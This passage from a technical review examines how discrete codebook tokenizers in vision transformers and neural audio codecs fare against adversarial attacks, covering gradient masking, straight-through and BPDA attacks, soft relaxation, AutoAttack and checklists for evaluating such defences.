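Mao, Jiang and colleagues justify the design partly by describing discrete tokens as invariant under small perturbations. They report no PGD run or other test with an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget in the main paper or its appendices, so their claim rests on the intuition that nearby embeddings share a code. This intuition holds only for shifts shorter than the margin.

The paper's own corruption results are mild evidence against the idea that invariant tokens absorb small changes. ImageNet-C includes mild versions of several kinds of noise and blur, which such tokens ought to handle, but the discrete-only model did slightly worse on it than the ordinary ViT. The test also includes severe corruptions, which could hide a benefit on the mild ones, but the averages show no sign of one.

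The discrete tokens did improve accuracy on sketches and renditions, where the change to the image is very large. We wouldn't expect the tokens of a drawing of a dog to match those of a photograph of the same dog. These gains more likely come from the ViT learning to use different evidence, which doesn't require any token to stay fixed.

### The pixel embedding bypasses the codebook

The model with the best corruption score has a second problem that would remain even if every token were perfectly stable. Its pixel embedding is continuous. Each of the 32 numbers is a weighted sum of the patch's pixel values, so an attacker who can move each value by ε can shift that number by up to

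ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₇₆₈|),

where the w's are the weights. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 4/255. The attacker raises each pixel value whose weight is positive and lowers the others, for a total shift of 0.12. If the signs of the changes were random, the shift would typically be about 0.004, or 28 times smaller.

Shortening the pixel embedding narrows this route. A patch has 768 dimensions, and an embedding of 32 weighted sums responds to changes in at most 32 directions, so a change in any of the other 736 leaves it the same. Only about a fifth of the length of a random change lies in those 32 directions. But attackers don't choose changes at random, and across the 196 patches they still have 6,272 directions in which they can affect the model without changing any discrete token.

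The stopped gradient makes it easy to overestimate the model's robustness. PGD follows the pixel gradient, which would normally include contributions from both the pixel embedding and the encoder, but the stop sets the encoder's contribution to zero. An attacker who runs standard PGD on the released model would therefore optimise only the change to the pixel embedding and would flip tokens only by accident.

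In the discrete-only model the whole gradient is zero, so PGD started at the clean image would not move, and the measured robust accuracy would equal the clean accuracy. Both cases are examples of gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients are useless to attackers.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), led by a different Mao, were the first to attack the model, using the combined version as a baseline for their own method in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Accuracy fell from 79.48% to 45.76%, while that of a ViT-B with strong data augmentation and no codebook fell from 79.91% to 44.32%.

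A difference of 1.4 points under a one-step attack is a very small gain for a defence. It may also overstate the codebook model's robustness, because Mao, Chen and colleagues don't explain how they took gradients through the lookup. If they kept the stop-gradient, the attack reached the model only through the pixel embedding, and that route alone lowered its accuracy by 34 points. They also tested both models on DamageNet, a fixed set of adversarial images made to fool other networks, where the codebook model scored 44.91% and the ordinary one 45.24%. Neither test uses PGD or AutoAttack on the codebook model, and the paper gives no budget for FGSM, so the model's robust accuracy in the usual sense is still unknown.

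### Discrete Adversarial Training

The method that Mao, Chen and colleagues propose, Discrete Adversarial Training (DAT), puts the codebook to a different use. Adversarial training usually lowers a vision model's clean accuracy, but language models often gain accuracy from it. Mao, Chen and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the input. An adversarial change to a sentence resembles a typing error that a person might make, while an adversarial change to pixels looks like nothing in a real photograph. So they use a VQ-GAN to turn pixel changes into changes of code. Each training step goes as follows:

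1. Pass the image x through the VQ-GAN to get a rebuilt image.
2. Run the classifier on the rebuilt image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels, and multiply the gradient by α = 0.1 to get a change δ.
3. Add δ to the original image and pass the sum through the VQ-GAN again. Some embeddings now have a different nearest code, and the decoder draws something slightly different in those places.
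4. Train the classifier on the result.

Computing the exact gradient would mean backpropagating through the VQ-GAN's decoder and encoder, which would more than triple the memory and computation. Step 2 avoids this by treating the entire VQ-GAN as the identity function, a larger version of the straight-through shortcut. DAT takes 3.5 times as long as normal training, while adversarial training with ten attack steps takes 11 times as long. DAT does not limit the size of δ, and adding a limit of 4/255 made hardly any difference in a test on a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network.

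DAT doesn't use the VQ-GAN at test time, when the classifier reads ordinary pixels, so it isn't a codebook bottleneck and its results don't measure the protection that a codebook lookup gives. For ViT-B, it raised clean accuracy from 79.91% to 81.46%, ImageNet-A accuracy from 19.03% to 30.15% and Rendition accuracy from 39.46% to 47.34%, and cut corruption error from 54.50 to 44.65. These scores are all better than those of the model with discrete tokens and a pixel embedding, but the discrete-only model does better than DAT on renditions and sketches.

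The evidence on attacks is more limited. Adding discrete tokens raised ViT-B's accuracy under FGSM from 44.32% to 51.82%, but its accuracy on DamageNet only from 45.24% to 45.70%. In the same comparison, ViT-B trained with AdvProp, an older method that adds pixel attacks to training, scored 72.38% under FGSM and 45.48% on DamageNet. Either FGSM greatly overstates the robustness of some of these models or DamageNet doesn't detect the differences between them, and both tests are too weak to show which.

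DAT also improved accuracy under AutoAttack, which Mao, Chen and colleagues ran on 5,000 images. The largest of their three perturbation budgets was 1/255, a quarter of the 4/255 usually used to evaluate adversarially trained ImageNet models. DAT also helped against two attacks that have no pixel budget, AdvDrop, which removes information from the image, and PerC-Adversarial, which makes colour changes that people hardly notice. The ViT did especially well against the colour changes.

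An experiment with ResNet-50 separates the parts of the method:

| ResNet-50 training images | FGSM | DamageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 12.19 | 5.94 |
| Images rebuilt by the VQ-GAN, no perturbation | 23.94 | 9.12 |
| Rebuilt images, 3.8% of codes replaced at random | 29.01 | 10.70 |
| DAT, 3.8% of codes changed by the gradient step | 30.66 | 14.42 |

Under FGSM, nearly 17 of the 18.5 points gained came without choosing codes adversarially, mostly from training on reconstructed images. But on DamageNet, the gradient step used to choose codes adversarially accounts for nearly half of the gain. Reducing the codebook from 16,384 codes to 256 left clean accuracy at 76.52% and lowered FGSM accuracy by only 0.2 points. We can't infer anything about margins from this, because the finished classifier never uses the codebook.

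The 3.8% also measures how stable tokens are. Mao, Chen and colleagues used a VQ-GAN with one token for every 8 × 8 block, which gives 784 tokens for a 224 × 224 image, so a step with α = 0.1 flips about 30 of them. Doubling α flips 7%, and α = 0.4 flips 13%, or about 100 tokens. The step follows the gradient of the classifier's loss and isn't designed to push embeddings across the borders between codes. Because δ is the gradient times α, these step sizes don't translate into a pixel budget. The tokenizer also differs from the one in the 2021 model. The results do show that a single gradient step changes some tokens, and an attacker can take many steps to change more.

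### What happens when the codebook stays in at test time

Mao, Chen and colleagues tried one variant that does work as a bottleneck, in which the VQ-GAN rebuilds every test image before classification. The ViT's FGSM accuracy rose from 51.82% to 61.65%, and ResNet-50's from 30.66% to 55.40%. Their DamageNet accuracy rose by 4.7 and 6.0 points, respectively. However, the ViT lost 1.3 points of clean accuracy and nearly 8 points on ImageNet-A, and its corruption error rose by almost 4 points. Mao, Chen and colleagues rejected the variant because of these losses and the extra computation at test time.

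The FGSM gains are hard to trust, because the paper again doesn't describe how the attack handled the codebook lookup, and a poor gradient would produce the same gains. The DamageNet test avoids this problem because it uses existing images and needs no gradient. The gains on DamageNet suggest that encoding and decoding an image removes some of a perturbation made for a different network. But those images were made without knowledge of the VQ-GAN, so a white-box attacker could do considerably better.

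### A vision transformer that sees only tokens

A ViT that reads only discrete tokens has no direct pixel input. *SeiT* (Park, Chun and colleagues, 2023) built such a model to save storage. It stores each training image as 1,024 tokens from a frozen tokenizer, which takes about 1% of the space of the original files. The tokenizer's codebook has 8,192 codes, but only 391 occur in the ImageNet training set.

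Gaussian noise lowered SeiT's accuracy by 13.2 points, from 74.0% to 60.8%. It lowered the accuracy of a pixel-based ViT of the same size, trained with similarly light data augmentation, by 13.3 points, from 78.0% to 64.7%. SeiT did better than this pixel model on renditions (26.0% against 20.8%) and sketches (23.0% against 18.1%). Mao, Jiang and colleagues, a separate group using a different tokenizer, also found gains when surface appearance changed but none under noise. A pixel model with strong augmentation beat SeiT on all three tests, scoring 75.1% under noise, 28.8% on renditions and 29.9% on sketches.

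Park and colleagues also attacked SeiT with APGD, using straight-through gradients for the lookup. Its accuracy was 73.98% on clean images and 73.95% at ε = 8 (conventionally 8/255), a difference of about 15 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, while the pixel model dropped to 2.8%. Taken at face value, this result would make SeiT one of the most robust ImageNet classifiers ever built, although its tokenizer was trained only to reconstruct images.

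Park and colleagues warn that the score could come from obfuscated gradients (also called gradient masking), which a simple straight-through attack can't detect. There are good reasons to agree with them. In the noise test, random changes to the pixels altered the tokens enough to lower accuracy by 13 points. Park and colleagues don't state how strong that noise was, so it may have exceeded the attack's budget, but when an optimised attack has almost no effect at 8/255, a failed attack is more likely than a perfect defence. Their second attack skipped the lookup and gave the ViT the encoder's continuous output while computing the perturbation, and it didn't lower accuracy at all.

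They left stronger attacks to future work, including attacks that change token indices directly. In 2026, Bhagwatkar and colleagues searched for perturbations that shift the tokenizer's own features, without using the classifier's loss. They describe their study as the first on the vulnerability of discrete image tokenizers.

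## How an adaptive attacker gets past the non-differentiable lookup

Park and colleagues' attack cost SeiT only 0.03 points of accuracy, and they suspected that the attack had poor gradients. The chain rule shows what a codebook does to them. Let x be a pixel value, h the pre-quantisation embedding, q the code that replaces it and L the loss. To work back from the loss to the pixel, the attacker's program multiplies the derivatives of the stages in between:

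∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂q · ∂q/∂h · ∂h/∂x.

Inside a cell, the lookup's derivative is zero, so the gradient through the lookup is zero too. The derivative doesn't exist on a border between cells, but borders have no volume, so embeddings almost never fall on one.

Suppose a codebook has the codes 0 and 2 on a line, an embedding lies at 0.6, and code 2 would make the classifier wrong. The attacker has to push the embedding 0.4 to the right, to the midpoint between the codes. But the loss is the same at 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61, so the gradient is zero. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it never leaves a clean starting image. If it starts at a random point within the budget, as it usually does, it stays there, and a 100-step attack tests only one random perturbation.

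If the lookup makes gradient attacks fail, measured accuracy is high even though the harmful images within the budget still exist. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Rounding any undefended network's final class scores to an extremely fine grid leaves it as easy to fool as before, but every gradient becomes zero or undefined, so PGD fails. An attacker can still estimate the slope by comparing the scores at two nearby points.

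### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) is the standard account of this failure. Some networks learn during training to mask their gradients, which misleads attackers. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that the defence's design makes unavoidable, and they find three causes. Shattered gradients, the kind a codebook lookup produces, come from operations whose derivative doesn't exist or is misleading. Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, such as running a network many times in a loop.

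Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, as robust to white-box attacks but without formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Within each defence's own perturbation budget, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two were adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a close variant of it. They also argued that a defence does not make a model more robust by slowing the search for an adversarial image, for example from one second to ten.

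Image quilting, one of the broken defences, rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images, much as a codebook would. It belonged to a group of image transformations, the best of which had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the strongest one to 0% with perturbations of the same size.

Defences still get broken, even though researchers now evaluate them better. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen later defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against some form of adaptive attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. Adversarial training has held up, but it scales poorly to large models and gives little protection against kinds of perturbation not used in training.

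### Straight-through gradients and BPDA

Athalye and colleagues proposed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack defences that shatter gradients. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass and replaces it with a differentiable function in the backward pass. If a defence g returns roughly its input, the obvious replacement is the identity function, and the attacker can then approximate the gradient of the whole classifier f(g(x)) by the gradient of f at g(x).

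An attacker can get past the lookup with the straight-through gradient, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced for training, so most codebook models already include it. Suppose the codes are 0 and 2 and an embedding is at 0.6, so the lookup returns 0. The program computes the slope of the loss at the code 0 and uses it unchanged as the slope at the embedding. If a larger code value would raise the loss, each step increases the embedding until it passes 1, where the lookup switches to the code 2.

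The attack is stronger when it runs the real lookup on the forward pass and uses the stand-in only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another. Park and colleagues' second attack on SeiT also used the stand-in on both passes, which probably explains why it had no effect.

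The straight-through gradient treats the lookup as the identity function, so it ignores where the other codes are. Suppose the codes are (0, 0) and (2, 0), the embedding is at (0.6, 0), and the slope of the loss at (0, 0) is 0.1 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The gradient moves the embedding mostly along the second coordinate. But the token changes only when the first coordinate crosses 1, so the attacker uses most of the budget on movement that can't change the token.

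BPDA also needs more steps than an ordinary attack, because each step is only approximate, and it can fall well short when the stand-in is poor. Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. They found adversarial images among the network's own outputs, so the defence gives no protection in principle, but BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time. Attackers can also try other stand-ins. *Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices* (2025) describes a rotation and rescaling, used in place of the identity in recent work on training codebooks.

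### Averaging over random changes

Attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT) against defences that behave differently on every run. A gradient from one run may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients of many runs before each step. One of the ICLR defences resized and padded every image at random. Its developers thought an attack over a large number of random choices would be computationally impossible, and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

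Averaging over noisy copies of the input helps an attacker even though a codebook lookup isn't random, because the lookup's output jumps at the borders between codes. If the attacker adds a little noise, some copies cross a border, and the average includes the model's behaviour on the other side.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes in the image alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly. With 400 steps of ordinary PGD, the loss fluctuated and the attack seemed to find adversarial images by luck. They then averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at every step, with a standard deviation equal to the budget of 8/255. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% on a normally trained network and 0.16% on an adversarially trained one. The paper that proposed the defence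 had claimed 13.1% and 50.0% respectively.

Averaging over noisy copies takes two million evaluations per image, which is a lot of compute for a large ViT. With a codebook, the exact gradient is also zero at every noisy copy, so averaging exact gradients gives zero. The attacker has to average straight-through gradients instead, or estimate the slope from differences in the loss.

### Soft relaxation

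Soft relaxation replaces the choice of one code with a weighted average of all of them. The weight of code eⱼ is

wⱼ = exp(−‖h − eⱼ‖² / τ) / Σₗ exp(−‖h − eₗ‖² / τ),

and the relaxed output is Σⱼ wⱼeⱼ. The temperature τ sets how sharply the weights favour the nearest code. This function has a derivative everywhere, and the derivative depends on where the codes are. For the embedding at 0.6 between the codes 0 and 2, it works out as follows:

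| Temperature τ | Weight of code 2 | Relaxed output | Change in output per unit change in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000002 | 0.000009 |

At a temperature of 10 the gradient is usable, but the relaxed output of 0.92 is far from the real output of 0, so the attacker is optimising against a poor approximation of the model. At 0.1 the output is almost exactly right, but the gradient is nearly zero. Attackers therefore start with a high temperature and lower it during the attack, so that early steps can respond to distant codes and later steps use a close approximation of the real model. The final test always uses the real lookup.

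In the two-dimensional example, both codes have the same second coordinate, so the relaxed output doesn't depend on the second coordinate of h. At a temperature of 1, the slope in the first coordinate rises from 0.1 to 0.11 and the slope in the second falls from 1 to 0, so the gradient now points directly towards the border.

The attack's weakness is its temperature schedule. The formula uses squared distances, so a tokenizer whose embeddings and codes are ten times larger needs a temperature a hundred times higher to get the same weights. A schedule that suits one codebook may make another's weights almost uniform or almost one-hot, and the attack then fails for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness.

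### Attacking the embedding

An attacker can also bypass the lookup by attacking the encoder, which is an ordinary differentiable network. Bhagwatkar and colleagues look for the perturbation that moves the pre-quantisation embeddings furthest from their clean positions, assuming that many will cross into other cells. The attack doesn't need labels, the codebook or the classifier. Without them, however, it isn't directed towards harmful flips over harmless ones, and it may use up the perturbation budget moving embeddings in directions where there is no border nearby.

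### Search without gradients, and what AutoAttack contains

Some attacks only look at the model's outputs. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, proposes a random change to a square block of pixels and keeps it if the class scores move the right way. A flat gradient can't stop it. Croce and Hein give it 5,000 queries per image, along with three attacks that do use gradients and run for 100 steps each:

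- APGD on the usual cross-entropy loss. The step size starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, APGD halves it if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and then resumes from the best image so far.
- APGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also with nine target classes.

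The second loss deals with a form of gradient masking that can occur without a codebook. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the class scores by a constant can cause this without changing any prediction. The second loss divides the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall, so the constant cancels. On one CIFAR-10 defence with 81.3% clean accuracy, APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 79.7%, while APGD with the second loss reduced it to 41.2%.

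Three of AutoAttack's four attacks therefore depend on gradients, so running it on a codebook model without a stand-in for the lookup effectively runs only Square Attack, which is a weak test. For an adversarially trained ImageNet model with 63.4% clean accuracy, accuracy at a budget of 4/255 fell to 46.8% under Square Attack and to 27.6% under all four attacks together. An unmodified AutoAttack run could overstate a codebook model's robustness by a similar margin. Bhagwatkar and colleagues avoid the problem by using straight-through gradients for the lookup.

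Croce and Hein's results on k-Winners-Take-All show both the value of gradient-free search and its limits. The original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. FAB failed on every image, the two APGD attacks reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. All four together reduced it to 18.5%. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack specifically for this defence and reached 0.16% at nearly the same perturbation budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that gradient-free attacks sometimes need more than 100,000 queries, whereas Square Attack is limited to 5,000 in AutoAttack.

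### A controlled comparison on speech

The clearest comparison of these attacks on one family of codebooks comes from speech recognition. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) passed recordings through one of three pretrained neural audio codecs (EnCodec, DAC or Mimi) before a speech recogniser (base-size Whisper or wav2vec 2.0) transcribed them. These codecs work like an image tokenizer with its decoder, but on waveforms and with residual quantisation.

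They varied the number of codebooks that the codec applies in sequence, using nine depths from 2 to 32. With few codebooks the rebuilt speech is crude. With many, it is faithful, and more of the perturbation may survive as well. The codecs and recognisers stayed the same while the attacker's knowledge changed, in three attacks of 100 steps each:

- PGD on the recogniser alone, with the codec added only for the final test, on 1,000 recordings.
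- BPDA with EOT, on 500 of the same recordings. The real codec runs forwards, the identity function stands in for it backwards, and each step averages over eight slightly noisy copies.
- PGD through a soft relaxation of every codebook, on the same 500, with the temperature falling from about 1.0 to 0.1. Prescott and colleagues call this SoftVQ-PGD.

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken, so it can exceed 100%. Budgets are ℓ∞ limits on the change to a waveform with values between −1 and 1. Without a codec, Whisper's word error rate was 5.25% on clean speech. Random noise at a budget of 0.005 hardly changed it (5.51%), but PGD raised it to 76.78%.

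Under PGD on the recogniser alone, codecs of intermediate depth often seemed to give the lowest error rates, because very shallow codecs damaged the speech and deep ones let more of the attack through. The neural codecs also did much better than the conventional compression formats MP3 and Opus. The table gives Whisper's word error rates in per cent. The first results column is for PGD that ignores the codec, and the others are for BPDA with EOT, but the row without a codec always uses plain PGD.

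| Codec | PGD, 0.001 | BPDA, 0.005 | BPDA, 0.01 | BPDA, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.46 | 76.78 | 82.09 | 95.52 |
| MP3 | 19.59 | 59.15 | 104.69 | 107.46 |
| Opus | 19.22 | 21.87 | 32.57 | 55.08 |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.53 | 7.10 | 11.15 | 24.66 |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.07 | 7.03 | 8.70 | 16.09 |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.94 | 7.04 | 10.77 | 23.15 |

At face value, the codecs defend very well against BPDA. At a budget of 0.005, an attacker who knows about the codec raises Whisper's error rate to only about 7%, compared with nearly 77% without the codec.

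The attacker who knew about the codec had five times the budget of the one who didn't, but did less damage to all three neural codecs (7.10% against 10.53% for EnCodec, for example). More knowledge and a larger budget can't make the best available attack weaker, so the search must have failed. Prescott and colleagues reached the same conclusion by tracking the loss during the attacks. BPDA barely raised it even at larger budgets, while SoftVQ-PGD raised it much more on both recognisers.

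SoftVQ-PGD also removed most of the advantage of intermediate depths. At 0.005 it produced substantially higher error rates than either other attack at shallow and intermediate depths. Under this attack, the error rate tended to fall or stay level as codebooks were added, with exceptions such as DAC in front of Whisper. Prescott and colleagues plot these results but don't give the numbers. They conclude that the apparent best depth depends on the attack as well as the codec. They used one temperature schedule throughout, so they don't present SoftVQ-PGD as the worst case.

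An earlier version of the paper, titled *Trade-offs between capacity and robustness in neural audio codecs* (2026), stated that the gains "persist under adaptive attacks". The researchers reversed this conclusion about the same defence after trying a better gradient.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the softmax. The BPDA attack replaced the entire codec, including its encoder and decoder, with the identity function, while SoftVQ-PGD computed real gradients through the encoder and decoder and approximated only the lookups. A third attack, with real gradients everywhere except the lookups and a straight-through gradient there, would have separated the two effects. The result is strong evidence against treating a whole tokenizer as the identity function, but weaker evidence that soft relaxation beats an ordinary straight-through gradient.

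This example is from speech, but the quantiser's mathematics is the same for images. In both cases the lookup compares distances between vectors, so its gradient is zero for the same reason and the same softmax gets round it. *Differentiable Vector Quantization for Rate-Distortion Optimization of Generative Image Compression* (2026) uses that softmax over code distances to train an image codec, and keeps the hard lookup for the codec's output.

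The error rates don't transfer to vision models because they depend on the codec's margins and on how much its encoder amplifies a perturbation, and a waveform budget has no pixel equivalent. The closest vision counterpart is the variant by Mao, Chen and colleagues that keeps the VQ-GAN at test time. Its gains under FGSM may also come from a poor gradient.

### Checks for a failed attack

Carlini and colleagues collected the mistakes that had made broken defences look robust and turned them into tests, several of which apply directly to codebooks.

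- Accuracy has to fall as the budget grows, and an unlimited attack has to bring it to zero. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing. If the measured accuracy stays above that, the attack is broken.
- An iterative attack has to beat a single-step one such as FGSM.
- White-box attacks have to beat gradient-free and transferred attacks, and on individual images as well as on average. Thermometer encoding, a way of discretising pixel values, failed this test in its own developers' results.
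- Random sampling shouldn't find adversarial images that the gradient attack missed. Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images.
- Doubling the number of steps shouldn't make the attack any more successful.

The straight-through attack on SeiT does badly on the first test, since a budget of 8/255 barely lowered accuracy.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, note that researchers had begun to treat the absence of five such warning signs as sufficient proof that a defence didn't rely on obfuscated gradients, although the signs don't cover every case. Carlini and colleagues likewise warn that a useless defence could satisfy their whole checklist. Tramèr and colleagues found that many researchers had reused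 an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to the new one. They don't think anyone can automate adaptive attacks.

### What an evaluation of a codebook defence has to report

None of the codebook ViTs described so far has been evaluated to the standard these papers set. For a codebook, such an evaluation would include at least the following.

1. The norm, the budgets and the clean accuracy, for an attacker who knows the encoder and the codebook. Limits belong on the perturbation, not on the method of finding it. The developers of Sabre, a defence that fell after a one-line fix to its code, had left out gradient-free attacks because they counted only gradient-based attackers in their threat model, according to their replies in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024).

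2. How gradients get past the lookup. The report should state whether the real lookup ran forwards, and whether the stand-in replaced only the lookup or the whole tokenizer. It should also confirm that the attack removed any stop-gradient left over from training, such as the one in Mao, Jiang and colleagues' model.

3. Several different attacks: straight-through gradients, soft relaxation with temperatures scaled to the codebook, an attack on the embeddings, and a gradient-free search with its number of queries. Each has a different blind spot.

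4. The worst result for each image over all the attacks. If two attacks each fool 40% of images but not the same ones, the model's accuracy is below 60%, and could be as low as 20%.

5. Accuracy at a range of budgets, up to one that brings it to zero, and evidence that more steps and new random starts don't lower it further.

6. The same attacks on the same network without the lookup, and on an adversarially trained ViT. If the attacks also fail on the network without the lookup, something is wrong with the attacks. The adversarially trained model shows whether the codebook adds anything to the best-established defence.

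7. The share of tokens that each attack flips. If a model sees only tokens, an attack with almost no flips hasn't tested the classifier behind the codebook. A high share doesn't show that the attack was strong, since Bhagwatkar and colleagues saw nearly every token change in attacks that failed.

8. The code and the trained weights, so that other people can try to break the defence.

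## Quantising the image before the network sees it

The oldest discrete defences replace each pixel, or each small patch of pixels, with the nearest value from a short list, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier without using an encoder. The attacker's budget and the margin are both distances between pixel values, so it is fairly easy to work out which codes an attacker can reach. Researchers have been attacking these defences since 2018, longer than they have attacked any feature codebook. The results below from before 2025 are best read as history, because they were measured against the attacks of their time.

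### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman et al., 2018) replaces each colour value between 0 and 1 with a row of bits. With l levels, bit k is 1 if the value is above k/l and 0 otherwise, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The design responds to an older argument that networks are easy to attack because they behave almost linearly, which lets many tiny changes add up. The encoding is nonlinear because each bit switches from 0 to 1 at a threshold.

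Gradients can't pass through the quantisation steps, so Buckman and colleagues wrote their own attack, which searches over the encoded bits. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), a model with the encoding kept 50% accuracy under this attack. Adversarial training against the same attack raised that to 79.16%, compared with 50.00% for the best previous defence.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the same models with BPDA. They used the real encoding on the forward pass and, on the backward pass, replaced each step function with a ramp that rises gradually above the threshold.

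| CIFAR-10 model, budget 0.031 | Developers' attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding and adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Without adversarial training, the model's accuracy had already fallen to 1% at half the budget, no better than an ordinary network's. An adversarially trained version kept 30%, less than the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept without any encoding. The encoding made the best available defence worse because the model had trained only against a weak attack.

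In the developers' own tests, adversarial images made for a different network cut the model's accuracy to 67%, while a white-box attack left it at 80%.

The thresholds are also close together. With ten levels they are 0.1 apart, so an attacker who can change a value by up to 0.031 in either direction can push it across a threshold from more than half of the possible starting values.

### Codebooks of pixel colours

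Evenly spaced levels do not depend on which colours occur in images. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested whether a codebook fitted to the data does better. Their algorithm counts how often each colour appears in the training images and makes the most common one a code. It then discards every pixel within a distance r of that code and repeats until it has k codes. A standard clustering method, k-medoids, gave similar results on most of the data sets.

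The attacks used the real codebook lookup in the forward pass and a soft relaxation of it in the backward pass. The table gives percentage accuracy without and with the codebook, which had 2 codes for MNIST and 300 for the colour images.

| Data, classifier's training, budget | Clean, without | Clean, with | Attacked, without | Attacked, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, 0.3 | 99.17 | 98.81 | 0.00 | 75.35 |
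| MNIST, adversarial, 0.3 | 98.40 | 98.17 | 92.72 | 97.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 2/255 | 95.01 | 91.30 | 4.20 | 7.60 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, 8/255 | 87.25 | 87.30 | 45.50 | 46.90 |
| ImageNet subset, ordinary, 1/255 | 94.50 | 89.30 | 27.50 | 34.80 |

The codebook helped a lot on MNIST but hardly at all on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet gain is weak evidence because that attack took only one step. Using fewer codes on CIFAR-10 added some robustness but greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. With two colours, the ordinary classifier's accuracy was 15.9% under attack and only 24.2% on clean images.

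Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to two conflicting requirements. The codes must be far enough apart that an attacker can't push a pixel from one to another, but the discretised images must keep enough detail to classify. Suppose each image is one pixel with a value between 0 and 1, and the class alternates over m equal intervals. With far fewer than m codes, each code covers intervals of different classes, so accuracy is poor. With about m codes, neighbouring codes are so close that a small perturbation moves the pixel to a code with another class.

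They also prove that discretisation works when the true colours are at least Γ apart, every pixel lies within Γ/8 of its true colour, and the algorithm finds each colour to within ν, where ν is less than Γ/16. An attacker with a budget of 5ν can then leave a pixel at most Γ/8 + 5ν + ν from its own code. That is less than Γ/2, and every other code is more than Γ/2 away, so no token changes. The classifier therefore only needs to be robust to errors of ν in the codes, a fifth of the attacker's budget. MNIST comes close to these conditions, since nearly all its pixels are almost black or almost white.

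This reasoning also gives a certificate, a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given image. For each pixel, the attacker can only reach codes whose distance is within 2ε of the nearest code's distance. If the classifier is right on every combination of these codes, the image is certified. On MNIST this certified 96.43% of test images at a budget of 0.1, compared with 94.18% for the best certified defence at the time. At a budget of 0.3 it certified 4.31%, mostly because there were too many combinations to check.

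In a median MNIST image, an attacker can move only about 47 of the 784 pixels to the other code. For a median CIFAR-10 image with 300 codes, an attacker can reach 300²⁷⁶ images. The roughly 4 million distinct colours in the CIFAR-10 training set crowd along the line of greys and form no separate clusters, so any border between codes has many pixels close to it.

Chen and colleagues say that their argument extends to defences that discretise patches, but it applies less directly to codebooks of learned features. The distribution of colours in photographs is fixed, whereas an encoder could in principle learn embeddings that form tight, well-separated clusters. That would help only if the encoder did not also amplify small changes to the image.

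Choosing new colours for each image relaxes the constraint a little. *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (2020) proves that, in a constructed case based on greyscale digits, a two-colour codebook taken from each image gives a stronger guarantee than any single codebook shared by all images. The proof doesn't extend to photographs.

### Adding noise before the lookup

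Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, combined a codebook for each image with random noise. Their method, RandDisc, needs no retraining of the classifier:

1. Sample 100 pixels from the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to each.
2. Pick k of these noisy colours as the codes, favouring colours far from those already picked. On ImageNet k was 5.
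3. Add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel of the image.
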